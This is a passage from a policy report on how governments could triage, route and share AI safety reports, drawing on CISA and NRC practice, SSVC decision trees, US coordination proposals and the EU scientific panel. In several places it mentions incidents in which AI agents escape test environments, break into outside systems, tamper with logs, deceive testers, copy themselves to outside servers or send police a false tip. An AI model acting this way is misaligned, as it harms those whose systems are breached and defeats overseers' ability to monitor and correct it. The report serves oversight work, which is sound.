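Each possible answer has a score, and each input has a weight. CISA multiplies the two and adds up the results, as *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains, to get a weighted average between 0 and 100. If *r* is the score of an answer and *w* the weight of its input, the total is

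T = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈

and with the lowest possible total set at 0 and the highest at 100, the final score is

Score = 100 × (T − lowest possible T) ÷ (highest possible T − lowest possible T).

The score falls into one of seven levels, from "Baseline – Negligible" to "Emergency". At the third-highest level, "High", CISA suggests that the agency declare a major incident, which the agency must report to Congress within seven days. The weights used to calculate the score are a matter of judgement. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a working version of the calculator, labels its weights as notional and advises organizations to set their own.

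An average works badly for a danger that has not yet caused harm. Suppose all eight inputs have equal weight and each is scored from 0 to 100. A developer finds that its model could disable hospital networks across the country. Nothing has happened yet, so six inputs score 0, while cross-sector dependency and potential impact score 100, for an average of 25. A moderate break-in at a county office that scores 40 on every input ranks higher. Even 25 is too high, because potential impact refers to an affected organization, and there isn't one yet.

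NCISS lets an agency enter "unknown" for the attack method or the location. But its lowest level is for an event that is "unsubstantiated or inconsequential", so a report that nobody has verified can get the same rating as one that investigators found trivial.

### How the NRC chooses an inspection

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must decide how large a team to send after something goes wrong at a nuclear plant. It has three grades of reactive inspection: a special inspection, an augmented inspection team and, for the most serious events, an incident investigation team. A special inspection has a leader and a written charter, and the NRC says it is meant to establish the facts and causes of the event and share them promptly.

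In its manual chapter on reactive inspections, the NRC (2023) gives staff two ways to choose between the grades. One is a list of deterministic criteria, which are features that an event either has or lacks. The other is an estimate of risk, chiefly the conditional core damage probability, which is the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged given what happened. Staff may use the list alone or combine it with the estimate.

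For example, suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts, and a last-resort cooling system that fails once in ten. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing all three is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 100,000. If one generator is out of service for repair that day, the probability rises to one in 1,000. No damage occurred in either case, but the second event was a hundred times more likely to cause it and deserves a larger team.

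A change notice from the NRC (2023) also gave staff seven days to complete the evaluation and provided for publishing decisions that are not sensitive. Earlier that year, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2023) had audited the process and asked for a well-defined screening procedure with examples and regular checks on whether the process was effective. The Office of the Inspector General records that the commission set up a review every five years in response, in November 2024. The NRC was still revising its process after almost five decades of regulating reactors, so a new AI office should not expect to get its screening right at the first attempt.

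### What carries over to AI

An AI office could adopt much of this now. It could issue a tracking number and a provisional rating within an hour, as CISA does, and finish its evaluation within a week, as the NRC does. It could attach an action to every rating and grade near misses by how many protections were left, which needs no statistics. For example, if a model's visa application still had to get past a filter, a human reviewer and the affected website's own checks before the State Department processed it, the near miss would be less serious than if only one of those protections remained.

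The probabilities do not carry over to AI, which has no comparable data on failure rates. Engineers know roughly how often a backup generator fails to start because plants have tested generators for decades, but nobody has a similar record of how often a monitoring tool misses an agent that leaves its test environment. Such a record would also soon be out of date, since developers release new models every few months and a monitor that caught the last one may miss the next. Failures in AI are also often not independent. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, and a trick that works for one can work for all of them. Multiplying small probabilities, as in the generator example, would then make the system look much safer than it is.

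The NRC's other route avoids this problem. An AI office could write its own deterministic criteria and escalate any report that meets one, such as an agent reaching a system outside the test, a model tampering with its logs, or the victim noticing before the developer did. Officials would have to agree on these criteria in advance. The criteria are crude and will sometimes send senior people to look at a trivial event, but officials can apply them on the first day with the facts the developer already has. They are also better than a made-up probability, which would look like a measurement.

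### A decision tree for dual-use capabilities

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposes an AI equivalent of SSVC, a shared decision tree that developers and government bodies would use to decide which capabilities to report and how urgently to respond. It suggests that the US standards agency NIST develop the tree with companies and security researchers. Nobody appears to have published such a tree by early December 2026, though an agency may have an unpublished one.

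Part of the difficulty is that the people using the tree must agree on what its values mean. One official might take "high" impact to mean ten deaths, while another might take it to mean a thousand. Kraprayoon and colleagues do give a marker for the most extreme cases, saying that a threat of hundreds or thousands of deaths should go to the President and the National Security Council.

CISA's existing decision tree can serve as a first draft. A hypothetical report shows where it fits and where it fails. Suppose a developer reports that an unreleased model can find unknown flaws in the control software of water treatment plants and write working attacks. In tests, the model took control of 7 of 10 simulated plants without human help. About 300 employees can use it. The company knows of no misuse and plans to release the model in five weeks.

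The analyst enters "none" for exploitation and "total" for technical impact, since the model took control of the plants. Water treatment is essential, so the merged rating for mission and well-being is high however the analyst rates casualties. Automation is harder to judge. The model worked alone, which suggests "yes", but CISA accepts a single effective barrier as grounds for "no". One of its examples is equipment that doesn't normally have an open connection to the internet. The simulated plants may have lacked a barrier that real ones have.

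SSVC does not allow "unknown" as an answer, but the analyst can run the decision tree once with "yes", which leads to Attend, and once with "no", which leads to Track*. Because the answer changes the outcome, this is the question to answer first. Someone who knows how water plants connect their control systems might settle it in a day. The office could record severity as high and confidence as low, because only the developer has tested the model, and set Wednesday as the deadline for choosing between Attend and Track*.

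Act is out of reach either way, because it requires active exploitation. That requirement makes sense for ordinary software flaws, which are so numerous that leaders can only deal with the ones attackers are using. It makes much less sense here, because the five weeks before release are the easiest time to protect the plants, and they would be wasted if the report reached the leadership only after an attack on one. An AI version of the tree needs at least one branch that reaches Act without any misuse. It could replace "exploitation" with a question about access that has three possible answers: only a few employees can use the capability, outsiders can or soon will, or someone has already misused it. The water report would get the middle answer because the release date is set, and the office could decide that this answer leads to Act when the possible harm is irreversible.

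### False alarms and missed reports

Triage will make mistakes however good the tree is, and most of the reports it flags may not be urgent. Suppose an office receives 500 reports a year, which is within the range of 100 to 1,000 that Kraprayoon and colleagues expected, and that 2% of them, or 10, are urgent. Suppose also that triage catches 90% of the urgent reports and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It then flags 9 urgent reports and 49 others. Only about 16% of the flagged reports are urgent, even though triage classifies 90% of all reports correctly.

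The reason is that urgent reports are rare. Even a small error rate among 490 ordinary reports produces more flags than a high success rate among 10 urgent ones. This problem may be smaller in ordinary cybersecurity. In 2024 the NCSC's incident team received 1,957 reports and found that 430 of them, or 22%, needed its support, according to IT Brew (2025). If 22% of the AI office's reports were urgent, the same triage would flag 138, and 72% of those would be urgent. Needing support is a lower standard than urgency, so this comparison somewhat overstates the NCSC's advantage. Nobody knows what percentage of AI reports would be urgent. That also depends on what developers choose to report. If they report only what already worries them, a larger share of reports will be urgent, but officials will not hear about as many problems.

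The office can raise or lower the threshold for flagging a report. The middle row of this table is the case above, and the error rates in all three rows are invented.

| Bar | Urgent reports caught | Ordinary reports wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Urgent share of flagged | Urgent reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 70%, wrongly flags 2%) | 7 | 10 | 17 | 41% | 3 |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 10%) | 9 | 49 | 58 | 16% | 1 |
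| Low (catches 100%, wrongly flags 30%) | 10 | 147 | 157 | 6% | 0 |

Lowering the bar from high to middle adds 41 checks and finds two more urgent reports, or about 20 checks for each. Lowering it from middle to low adds 99 checks and finds one more. This second step is worthwhile if missing an urgent report is worse than doing 99 checks. In general, the office should check a report when the probability that it is urgent, multiplied by the harm of missing an urgent one, exceeds the burden of the check.

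For AI, this favours a low bar, at least financially. If a full check takes one person five working days, 99 checks would need a little over two extra staff. Kraprayoon and colleagues budgeted $400,000 a year for each employee, so finding the tenth urgent report would cost around $900,000. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that missing it would cause $1 billion in damage, California's threshold for a catastrophe, would mean an expected loss of $1 million.

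The stronger argument for a higher bar is that money cannot quickly buy everything a check needs. Few people can judge a claim about a pathogen or a power grid, and if 157 reports wait for the same few experts, the urgent ones wait too. Each check also involves questioning the developer, which may share less after several checks that lead nowhere. People who see false alarms every day come to expect them. When an alert came on June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff had a plausible explanation for it.

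A short call to the developer before each full check can ease the trade-off. Suppose the office sets the low bar and starts with an hour's call about each of the 157 reports. If the calls rule out 80% of the false alarms and none of the urgent reports, 39 reports remain for a full check, including all 10 urgent ones. That is fewer than under the middle bar. This assumes that the office never dismisses an urgent report by mistake after a call, which is risky because the developer may sincerely believe that nothing is wrong.

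An office can count its false alarms, but it will not discover which reports it wrongly dismissed until something goes wrong. In a related process, the NRC screens the findings of routine inspections with a set of questions. It tested those questions against known events from 1996 to make sure they would not screen out findings of proven importance. That year's records included fourteen events in which the probability of core damage had exceeded one in a million. An AI office could test its triage in the same way on the cases of 2026, but it would have far fewer. With five cases, even a perfect result would mean little, because a process that misses 45% of urgent reports would catch all five about once in 20 tries.

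## Which agency leads and who else is told

After triage, a report needs a lead agency, the body responsible for the government's response in the field the report concerns. A government can have one central office receive every report and pass it to the right agency, or it can have developers report directly to the agency for each field.

### The early-warning proposal of O'Brien and colleagues

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed plan for a central office. The memo by Kraprayoon and colleagues, which proposed the AI decision tree, is a shorter version of that paper. Both borrow from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw often tells a coordinator, who gives the software's maker time to fix it before the details become public.

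The plan gives people and organizations one of three roles. Finders discover a dangerous capability, and may be the developer's own staff, evaluators under contract, government testers or independent researchers. The coordinator is a government office that collects their reports, ranks them and sends the important ones on. Defenders can act on the danger, including government agencies, AI companies and other businesses, such as firms that make DNA to order. Companies could still talk to individual agencies as they do now.

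Congress or the President would name a lead agency for each field in advance. That agency would run a working group of other agencies, companies and civil society organizations to check reported threats and write response plans. For nuclear weapons, Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department.

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the plan, a company finds partway through training that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The company tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA, the lead agency for cyber threats. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model. Over the following months, federal agencies and the company use the model to find flaws across several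 sectors so that the owners of the affected systems can patch them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

The story depends on the hostile country taking a year to catch up. If it had caught up in three months, it would have found many of the flaws still open. The report is also easy to route because it clearly belongs to CISA.

Kraprayoon and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year: $6 million for staff, $1.5 million for technology, $300,000 for outreach and meetings, and $200,000 for training. If it received 100 reports a year, the low end of their range, it would spend $80,000 per report, and each employee would handle about seven a year. If it received 1,000, it would spend $8,000 per report, and each employee would get a new one every three or four working days. That is enough time to sort reports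 but not to test models, so the lead agencies would have to do the testing, and the estimate does not include their costs.

The memo proposes placing the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, because BIS already received developers' test results under a 2023 executive order. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the main reason for choosing BIS no longer applies. The table shows the advantages the memo lists for BIS and the alternatives, alongside what appear to be the main drawbacks.

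| Candidate | Advantages | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Knows AI hardware; has contacts among companies that supply computing power | Shared little of what it received with other agencies |
| CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) | Expertise in AI safety; not a regulator, so companies may speak more freely | Cannot compel a company to do anything |
| CISA | Already shares cyber threat information across government and with companies; can hold advisory meetings in private | Knows much less about biology or model behaviour |
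| Energy Department's office for emerging technologies | Classified test facilities; links to nuclear security | Much smaller than the others |

CISA now looks like the best of the four to lead on incidents, since it already answers federal agencies' reports within an hour. CAISI is the better choice for capability findings.

### Central, direct and mixed reporting

A central office reduces the number of reporting arrangements that companies and agencies need. Kraprayoon and colleagues expect most early reports to come from 5 to 10 companies. If ten companies each report directly to six agencies, they need 60 separate arrangements, each with a contact who answers at night and a secure way to send files. With a central office, they need 16, one for each company and agency.

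A central office can also see patterns across agencies. In October 2026, the State Department knew about Anthropic's visa applications, and the Philadelphia police knew that one of the company's models had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. Either might have looked like an oddity on its own, but someone who saw both would ask whether Anthropic's test environment had a more general problem.

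The best argument for direct reporting is that the first person to read the report understands it and can act on it. Direct reporting also means fewer people see the details. A central office would hold descriptions of every dangerous capability developers had reported, which would make it an attractive target for spies. If its head answers to a president who wants good news about AI, the office could also hold back an unwelcome report.

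As a rough calculation, suppose a central office takes one day to forward a report, and a report sent directly to the wrong agency loses five days, the time Services Australia took to bring in the Australian Signals Directorate after the Medicare email. Direct reporting is then faster on average than going through the central office, unless more than one report in five goes to the wrong agency. A report of an ordinary software flaw will nearly always reach the right agency, but a report about an agent that left its test environment, filled in forms on a government website and tampered with its logs is more likely to go to the wrong one.

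A developer can avoid the choice by sending the same report to the central office and the field agency at the same time. Anthropic did roughly this with the visa applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the company contacted the State Department on October 8, and that the White House's Super Intelligence Force disclosed that it had heard from the company on October 9. With two recipients, each may assume the other is acting. A rule that the field agency leads until the central office names someone else would prevent this.

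If Congress does not fund an office, Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest an independent coordinator at an organization such as MITRE, which runs research centres for the government. Companies might trust this coordinator more than they would a government office, but it could not order an agency to act.

### Dangers that no agency owns

Direct reporting does not work when no agency is responsible for a danger. No US agency is clearly assigned to respond when a developer loses control of its model, for instance because the model deceives its testers or copies itself to outside servers.

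The developer is the natural first responder, since it can usually shut the model down faster than anyone else. But someone outside the company has to check that the shutdown worked, because a developer can be wrong about this, as OpenAI was in July. If a model has copied itself to another company's servers, perhaps in another country, its developer cannot shut down the copy.

Proposals in Washington fill little of this gap. In November, House Republicans introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would investigate major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent them, but only after a majority of its members voted to open a case. Its investigations may produce useful lessons, but this process is unsuited to running a response.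 Another bill would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's existing role as the lead agency for the information technology sector. In August, a report covered in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) called for AI to become a separate critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in the lead. CISA's job would be to protect AI companies' models and data centres from attack, which is different from responding when a company's own model carries out the attack.

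Until Congress assigns the job, the central office should lead on any report that no field agency claims, and CAISI should serve as its technical adviser. Developers would then at least have an office to contact.

### Who gets to read what

Once there is a lead agency, it has to decide how much to tell everyone else. The usual principle is need to know: people get the parts of a report that they need for their own task. For the hypothetical model that can attack water treatment plants, the division might look like this:

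| Reader | Needs | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees water security | The affected software, the flaws and how the attack works | How the developer trained the model |
| Evaluators who repeat the test | Access to the model, its instructions and the simulated plants | The names of real plants with the same flaws |
| Plant owners | Which equipment to patch or disconnect, and by when | How the attack works |
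| White House officials | Severity, confidence and the release date | Most technical details |

Parts of the report may be classified, especially if officials have added intelligence about who might misuse the capability, and most plant owners have no security clearance. Agencies therefore write a "tear line" into a document, and the text below it omits the secrets so that it can go to a wider audience. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, recommends tear lines along with one-time briefings for people who need a particular secret. Hersman expects clearances for company staff to stay slow and rare. Clearances are also open only to US citizens, which excludes many AI company employees.

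The law can stop information from reaching the government. Export controls and rules against spreading weapons knowledge restrict who may pass on certain technical findings. A company whose model gives good answers about weapons design may therefore take a legal risk by writing those answers down and sending them to someone. Hersman points out that keeping quiet can then be safer. Written agreements can solve part of the problem. Kraprayoon and colleagues describe contracts, used mostly by the Department of Homeland Security, in which an agency promises to keep a company's information confidential and not to use it in an antitrust case. But a contract cannot override a criminal statute, so Congress would have to create some of the protection.

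### What secrecy cost in the cryptography case

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies did not identify the discoveries and said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

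A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that includes some of the new quantum-resistant standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) write in *Feds* that it was not clear whether the agencies meant this research. The NSA referred to several companies, and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who confirmed that his company had been briefed. He called the matter "a big deal" but said he could not yet give all the details. The briefing meant Cloudflare could start with whatever was weakest, while a hospital or a small bank had to guess where to start. Prince and the agencies also gave rather different impressions of how worried people should be.

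There were good reasons to withhold the details. Naming a weak method shows attackers where to look, and the NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. Secrecy probably did limited damage here because the advice was to move to the new standards whatever the discovery was, and federal agencies already had orders to do that. Secrecy would do far more damage if the right action depended on the details. For example, a water plant needs to know which equipment is affected before it can disconnect it.

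The case also shows that several agencies can respond together without an obvious lead. The joint statement gave the public one assessment, and on December 3 the White House repeated it after meeting AI companies. Agreeing on a joint text takes time, though, and this threat was not immediate.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other leaders as Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). These officials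 all have other full-time jobs, and little is public about the staff who would read a report that arrived outside working hours.

STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in AI. If the count began on October 4, the deadline is February 1, 2027. The group is also expected to review how AI incidents are reported and how the government could respond better under its existing authorities. Without waiting for that review, the group declared on October 9, five days after its launch, that reporting incidents was "not optional".

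The legal basis for that demand is thin. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the executive order that introduced the term "super intelligence" puts no obligations on companies. The accord that six technology companies signed the same day is voluntary. In its statement, printed in full by Curi and colleagues, the Force tells the AI companies to honour their obligations. It cites a memorandum of understanding with them, apparently meaning the accord. It is unclear whether a formal order gives the Force any power of its own.

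Its members do have power. The FTC can demand documents and sue companies that deceive consumers, and the Pentagon is a major customer. The Justice Department has a task force of its own, announced on November 5, which includes the FBI and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force will also keep investigations by different prosecutors from conflicting. But each agency can enforce only the laws it already has, and failing to report an AI incident does not obviously break any federal law.

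These links make a company's lawyers more careful. The Force expects companies that report incidents to cooperate fully with law enforcement, so a company that reports one may itself be investigated. That is reasonable after a serious crime, but it discourages developers from reporting near misses that nobody else has noticed.

Clayton also heads the intelligence community, which creates a further conflict because intelligence agencies sometimes prefer to keep a software flaw secret and use it against adversaries. The US has an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret. If a developer reported that a model had found hundreds of new flaws, that question would arise for each one, in a group Clayton leads. Having him in charge does make it easier to handle secrets and to find out whether a foreign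 government is interested in the same capability.

### A fusion centre or a regular meeting

Hersman wants a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, where cleared experts from government and AI companies would pool what they know. The government would learn about suspicious users and dangerous test results, and the companies would learn what weapons programmes and terrorist groups are trying to do, which would help them design better safeguards and tests. Under the early-warning plan, most information flows from the companies to the government.

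Hersman's example of the current disorder is the government's decision on June 12, 2026 to make Anthropic take down two of its models. Anthropic disputed the reasons and restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. She calls this a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went.

The centre would begin with biological risks, where channels between companies and government are weakest, and would also conduct classified evaluations. Firewalls would keep regulators and police from using the shared information to punish companies, which is nearly the opposite of the Super Intelligence Force's approach. This would make companies more willing to talk, but it would also prevent the centre from passing on evidence of negligence. The firewalls should therefore not cover incidents in which someone was hurt.

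Such a centre needs secure buildings, computers, clearances and probably new law. A cheaper alternative is a council of senior officials from each field agency who meet every week to go through the open reports. It could start at once, and it would suit slow problems, such as a finding that two agencies each think belongs to the other. But it would be too slow for an intrusion that began the day after a meeting, and its members would have nowhere to test a model. If both existed, the council could assign reports to lead agencies and the centre could handle the few that need secret intelligence. The council is the better first step because most of the delays of 2026 came from people not being told, which a regular meeting can fix.

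### Telling other governments

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues) covers only US companies, US law and the US government, but a government may need to hear about a model that foreign companies developed and tested.

The clearest case for telling another government is when a model enters that government's systems. It should be told at once so that it can secure them and look for other damage. As far as is known, OpenAI, not the US government, told Australia about the Medicare breach. The developer can probably notify the affected government fastest, but its own government should check that it has done so and know which foreign official to call.

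Deciding whether to tell allies about a dangerous capability is harder. Allies can prepare their own defences if they know about it, but every extra government adds people who might leak it. Sharing makes most sense when the ally can act on the information, for example by patching equipment that both countries use. Hersman thinks a joint international centre would take too long to negotiate and prefers to build on existing links, such as the one between CAISI and UK AISI, and later perhaps the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Export controls could restrict sharing even among these countries.

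In the cryptography case, the only people Matishak and Martin mention as having advance notice of Anthropic's results are outside cryptographers and the US government. Other governments that rely on the same standards may have found out at the same time as the public.

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could matter a great deal if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese government network, because the break-in would look to the network's defenders like an attack by the US government. Promptly telling China that a company's test had gone wrong, with enough detail for China to verify it, might prevent retaliation. China would have reason to doubt the message, since a government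 caught spying could tell the same story.

The US government can only use the channel to share what it knows. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice that its agent had been in the Medicare portal, and Chinese investigators could have drawn their own conclusions long before then. Neither government is likely to use the channel to describe a new dangerous capability, because the other might try to copy it.

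## Consulting experts in national security, public health and other fields

The agency leading the response to a safety report can usually call on AI specialists, at CAISI or in its own offices. They can check how the developer tested its model and whether the reported score is right. But if the model answered most of a set of virology questions correctly, they can't tell whether those answers would bring someone closer to making a dangerous virus, so the agency also needs a virologist. Other reports call for a water engineer, an epidemiologist or an intelligence analyst.

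### What each kind of expert can answer

Laboratory work tends to fail at particular steps, often for reasons that nobody writes down. A biologist who has done the work knows which steps those are and can tell whether the model removes a real obstacle. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that it measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. The biologist must judge how large the gap between the two is. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a biological report include the testers' skills and any specialist tools they gave the model. This information would help the biologist because a good result is weaker evidence of the model's ability if the testers supplied most of the skill.

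Public health experts start by assuming the pathogen exists. They can say whether a vaccine would stop it, how soon doctors would notice the first cases, and how many people might die before then.

In cybersecurity, the main question is whether a finding threatens systems in use. For the hypothetical model that can attack water plants, an engineer could say how many real plants have the same equipment as the simulated ones, whether staff could run the pumps by hand, and how long the owners would need to install a fix.

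Intelligence analysts can say whether an adversary could exploit the capability and whether it wants to. Developers depend on these analysts more than they may realise. Hersman quotes a danger threshold that a model crosses if it substantially helps the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states. Applying that threshold requires knowing what those programmes can already do, and most of that knowledge is classified. A developer may therefore report in good faith that its model is below the threshold and be wrong.

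Kolt and colleagues want outside experts to have deep knowledge of a field in which the government lacks it. They also want them to have what they call a security mindset, the ability and inclination to see how someone could exploit a system. Many excellent scientists lack this mindset because they are trained to make things work. Under the framework, the experts would also advise the government on what developers should report, before any report arrives.

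### The bodies that governments consult

The United States has no single expert body for safety reports. CISA and the NSA have expertise in software and encryption, the Energy Department's national laboratories in nuclear weapons, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health in disease.

In November 2024, the Commerce Department set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring such experts together. CAISI's predecessor chaired it, and its first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. How active the taskforce was in 2026 is unclear from public information. When Hersman described in July which existing structures a new threat centre could work with, she named CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum but not TRAINS. She used to run a defence agency, so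 the omission suggests that the taskforce was not prominent, though it may have been working out of public view. The newer Super Intelligence Force is no substitute, because its known members are senior officials rather than specialists in the threatened fields.

UK AISI can consult the NCSC on cyber threats, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on weapons, and the UK Health Security Agency on disease. In an emergency, the government's chief scientific adviser can also convene the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, best known for its work during the Covid-19 pandemic. These experts still need evidence to assess. Until October 11, 2026, the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving UK AISI early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

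The European Union has agencies in two of the main fields, ENISA for cybersecurity and a centre in Stockholm for disease control. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May a Commission spokesperson named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as possible recipients of a cyber model that OpenAI had offered to share. The EU has also set up a more formal arrangement for advice on general-purpose models.

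### The EU scientific panel

The European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on June 1, 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The experts advise the AI Office and national authorities for renewable two-year terms. Most of them work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

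The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for choosing panel members. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, gets one to three members, provided it has a qualified applicant. Nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the 60 seats. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, objected in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that very small countries might not have anyone with deep knowledge of advanced AI. Zenner wanted renowned researchers and people who test models independently, and complained that earlier EU expert groups had consisted of generalists.

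The Commission seems to have included both. The panel's members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most prominent AI researchers, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the independent evaluator Apollo Research. The Commission's description of the members' expertise mentions cyber offence, model evaluation and the measurement of computing power, but not biology or public health. A few members specialise in biosecurity, including Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, but the AI Office would still have to consult experts outside the panel about a serious biological concern.

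Panel members can press the AI Office in two ways. The milder one is to ask it to obtain documents from a developer. To do this, the member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, needs the backing of a third of the panel (20 people). The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

The panel's stronger option is a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for the AI Act's most capable class. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the reasons. Issuing it takes a simple majority of all members, which is 31 votes. The AI Office again has two weeks to close the alert or start using its powers, after informing the board on which the member states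 sit. If it asks for more details first, the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.

An alert obliges the AI Office to make a decision, which matters most when officials would rather wait. But when the AI Office obtains confidential documents for the panel, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task, normally two, may read them. If those documents are the main evidence, at least 28 of the 31 members who vote for an alert must rely on what three colleagues can tell them without breaking confidentiality. The Commission also pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The panel does not appear to have issued an alert by early December 2026.

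The AI Act scientific panel advised on the year's incidents. On October 9, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, convened a special meeting about models that escape their developers' control, people's ability to monitor them, and AI that improves itself. Punto Informatico reports that she mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. After the meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent the questions on November 6.

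Punto Informatico also says the panel's advice led to questions about security, outside testing and monitoring, but it appears to confuse these with an earlier round. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the AI Office's first formal requests on those subjects to August 29, six weeks before the special meeting.

The panel's contribution was useful but slow. Its members had been in place for seven weeks when OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. The special meeting took place 80 days later, and the questions followed 28 days after the meeting. Part of the delay was because the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2, but the experts could have started drafting questions in July.

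### Structured elicitation, step by step

When experts discuss a question in a meeting, the first confident speaker or the most senior person can sway everyone else. Structured elicitation is a family of methods for collecting expert judgements without this effect. Most versions have the same five steps, which the hypothetical water-plant report can illustrate.

The office begins with a precise question, such as "If the developer releases the model on schedule and plant owners change nothing, how likely is it that within six months someone will use it to cut off water to at least 10,000 people for a day?" This specifies the conditions, the period and the outcome, and later events could show whether the outcome occurred. "Is this model dangerous to water plants?" is too vague, because two experts can both say yes and mean different things.

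Next, each expert privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it. It also helps if the office asks for the lowest and highest values the expert finds plausible, because one expert who answers 5% may not be surprised by 30%, while another would never go above 6%.

A coordinator then circulates the estimates and reasons, usually without names. Suppose one expert says 1% because water plants keep their control systems off the internet, and another says 40% because contractors at small plants often leave a remote connection open so they can do repairs from home. Comparing these reasons is the most valuable part of the exercise, because it shows that the experts disagree about a fact the office can check with a few telephone calls.

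After reading the reasons, the experts revise their estimates, again in private and without having to reach a consensus. The office then combines the revised estimates into one.

Suppose the five revised estimates are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. Their mean is 58% ÷ 5 = 11.6%. The median, the value in the middle, is 5%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. If *p* is a probability, the odds are

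o = p ÷ (1 − p),

so the five estimates become 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.1111 and 0.6667. Multiplying them together and taking the fifth root gives 0.0604. To get back to a probability, the office divides the result by one plus itself: 0.0604 ÷ 1.0604 = 5.7%.

The choice of method can determine whether a precaution appears worth taking. If the precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 10%. The mean is above 10%, and the other two estimates are below it. The table shows how each method's result changes when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

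| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% | 11.6% | 5% | 5.7% |
| The highest rises to 80% | 19.6% | 5% | 8.0% |
| The lowest falls to 0.01% | 11.4% | 5% | 2.3% |

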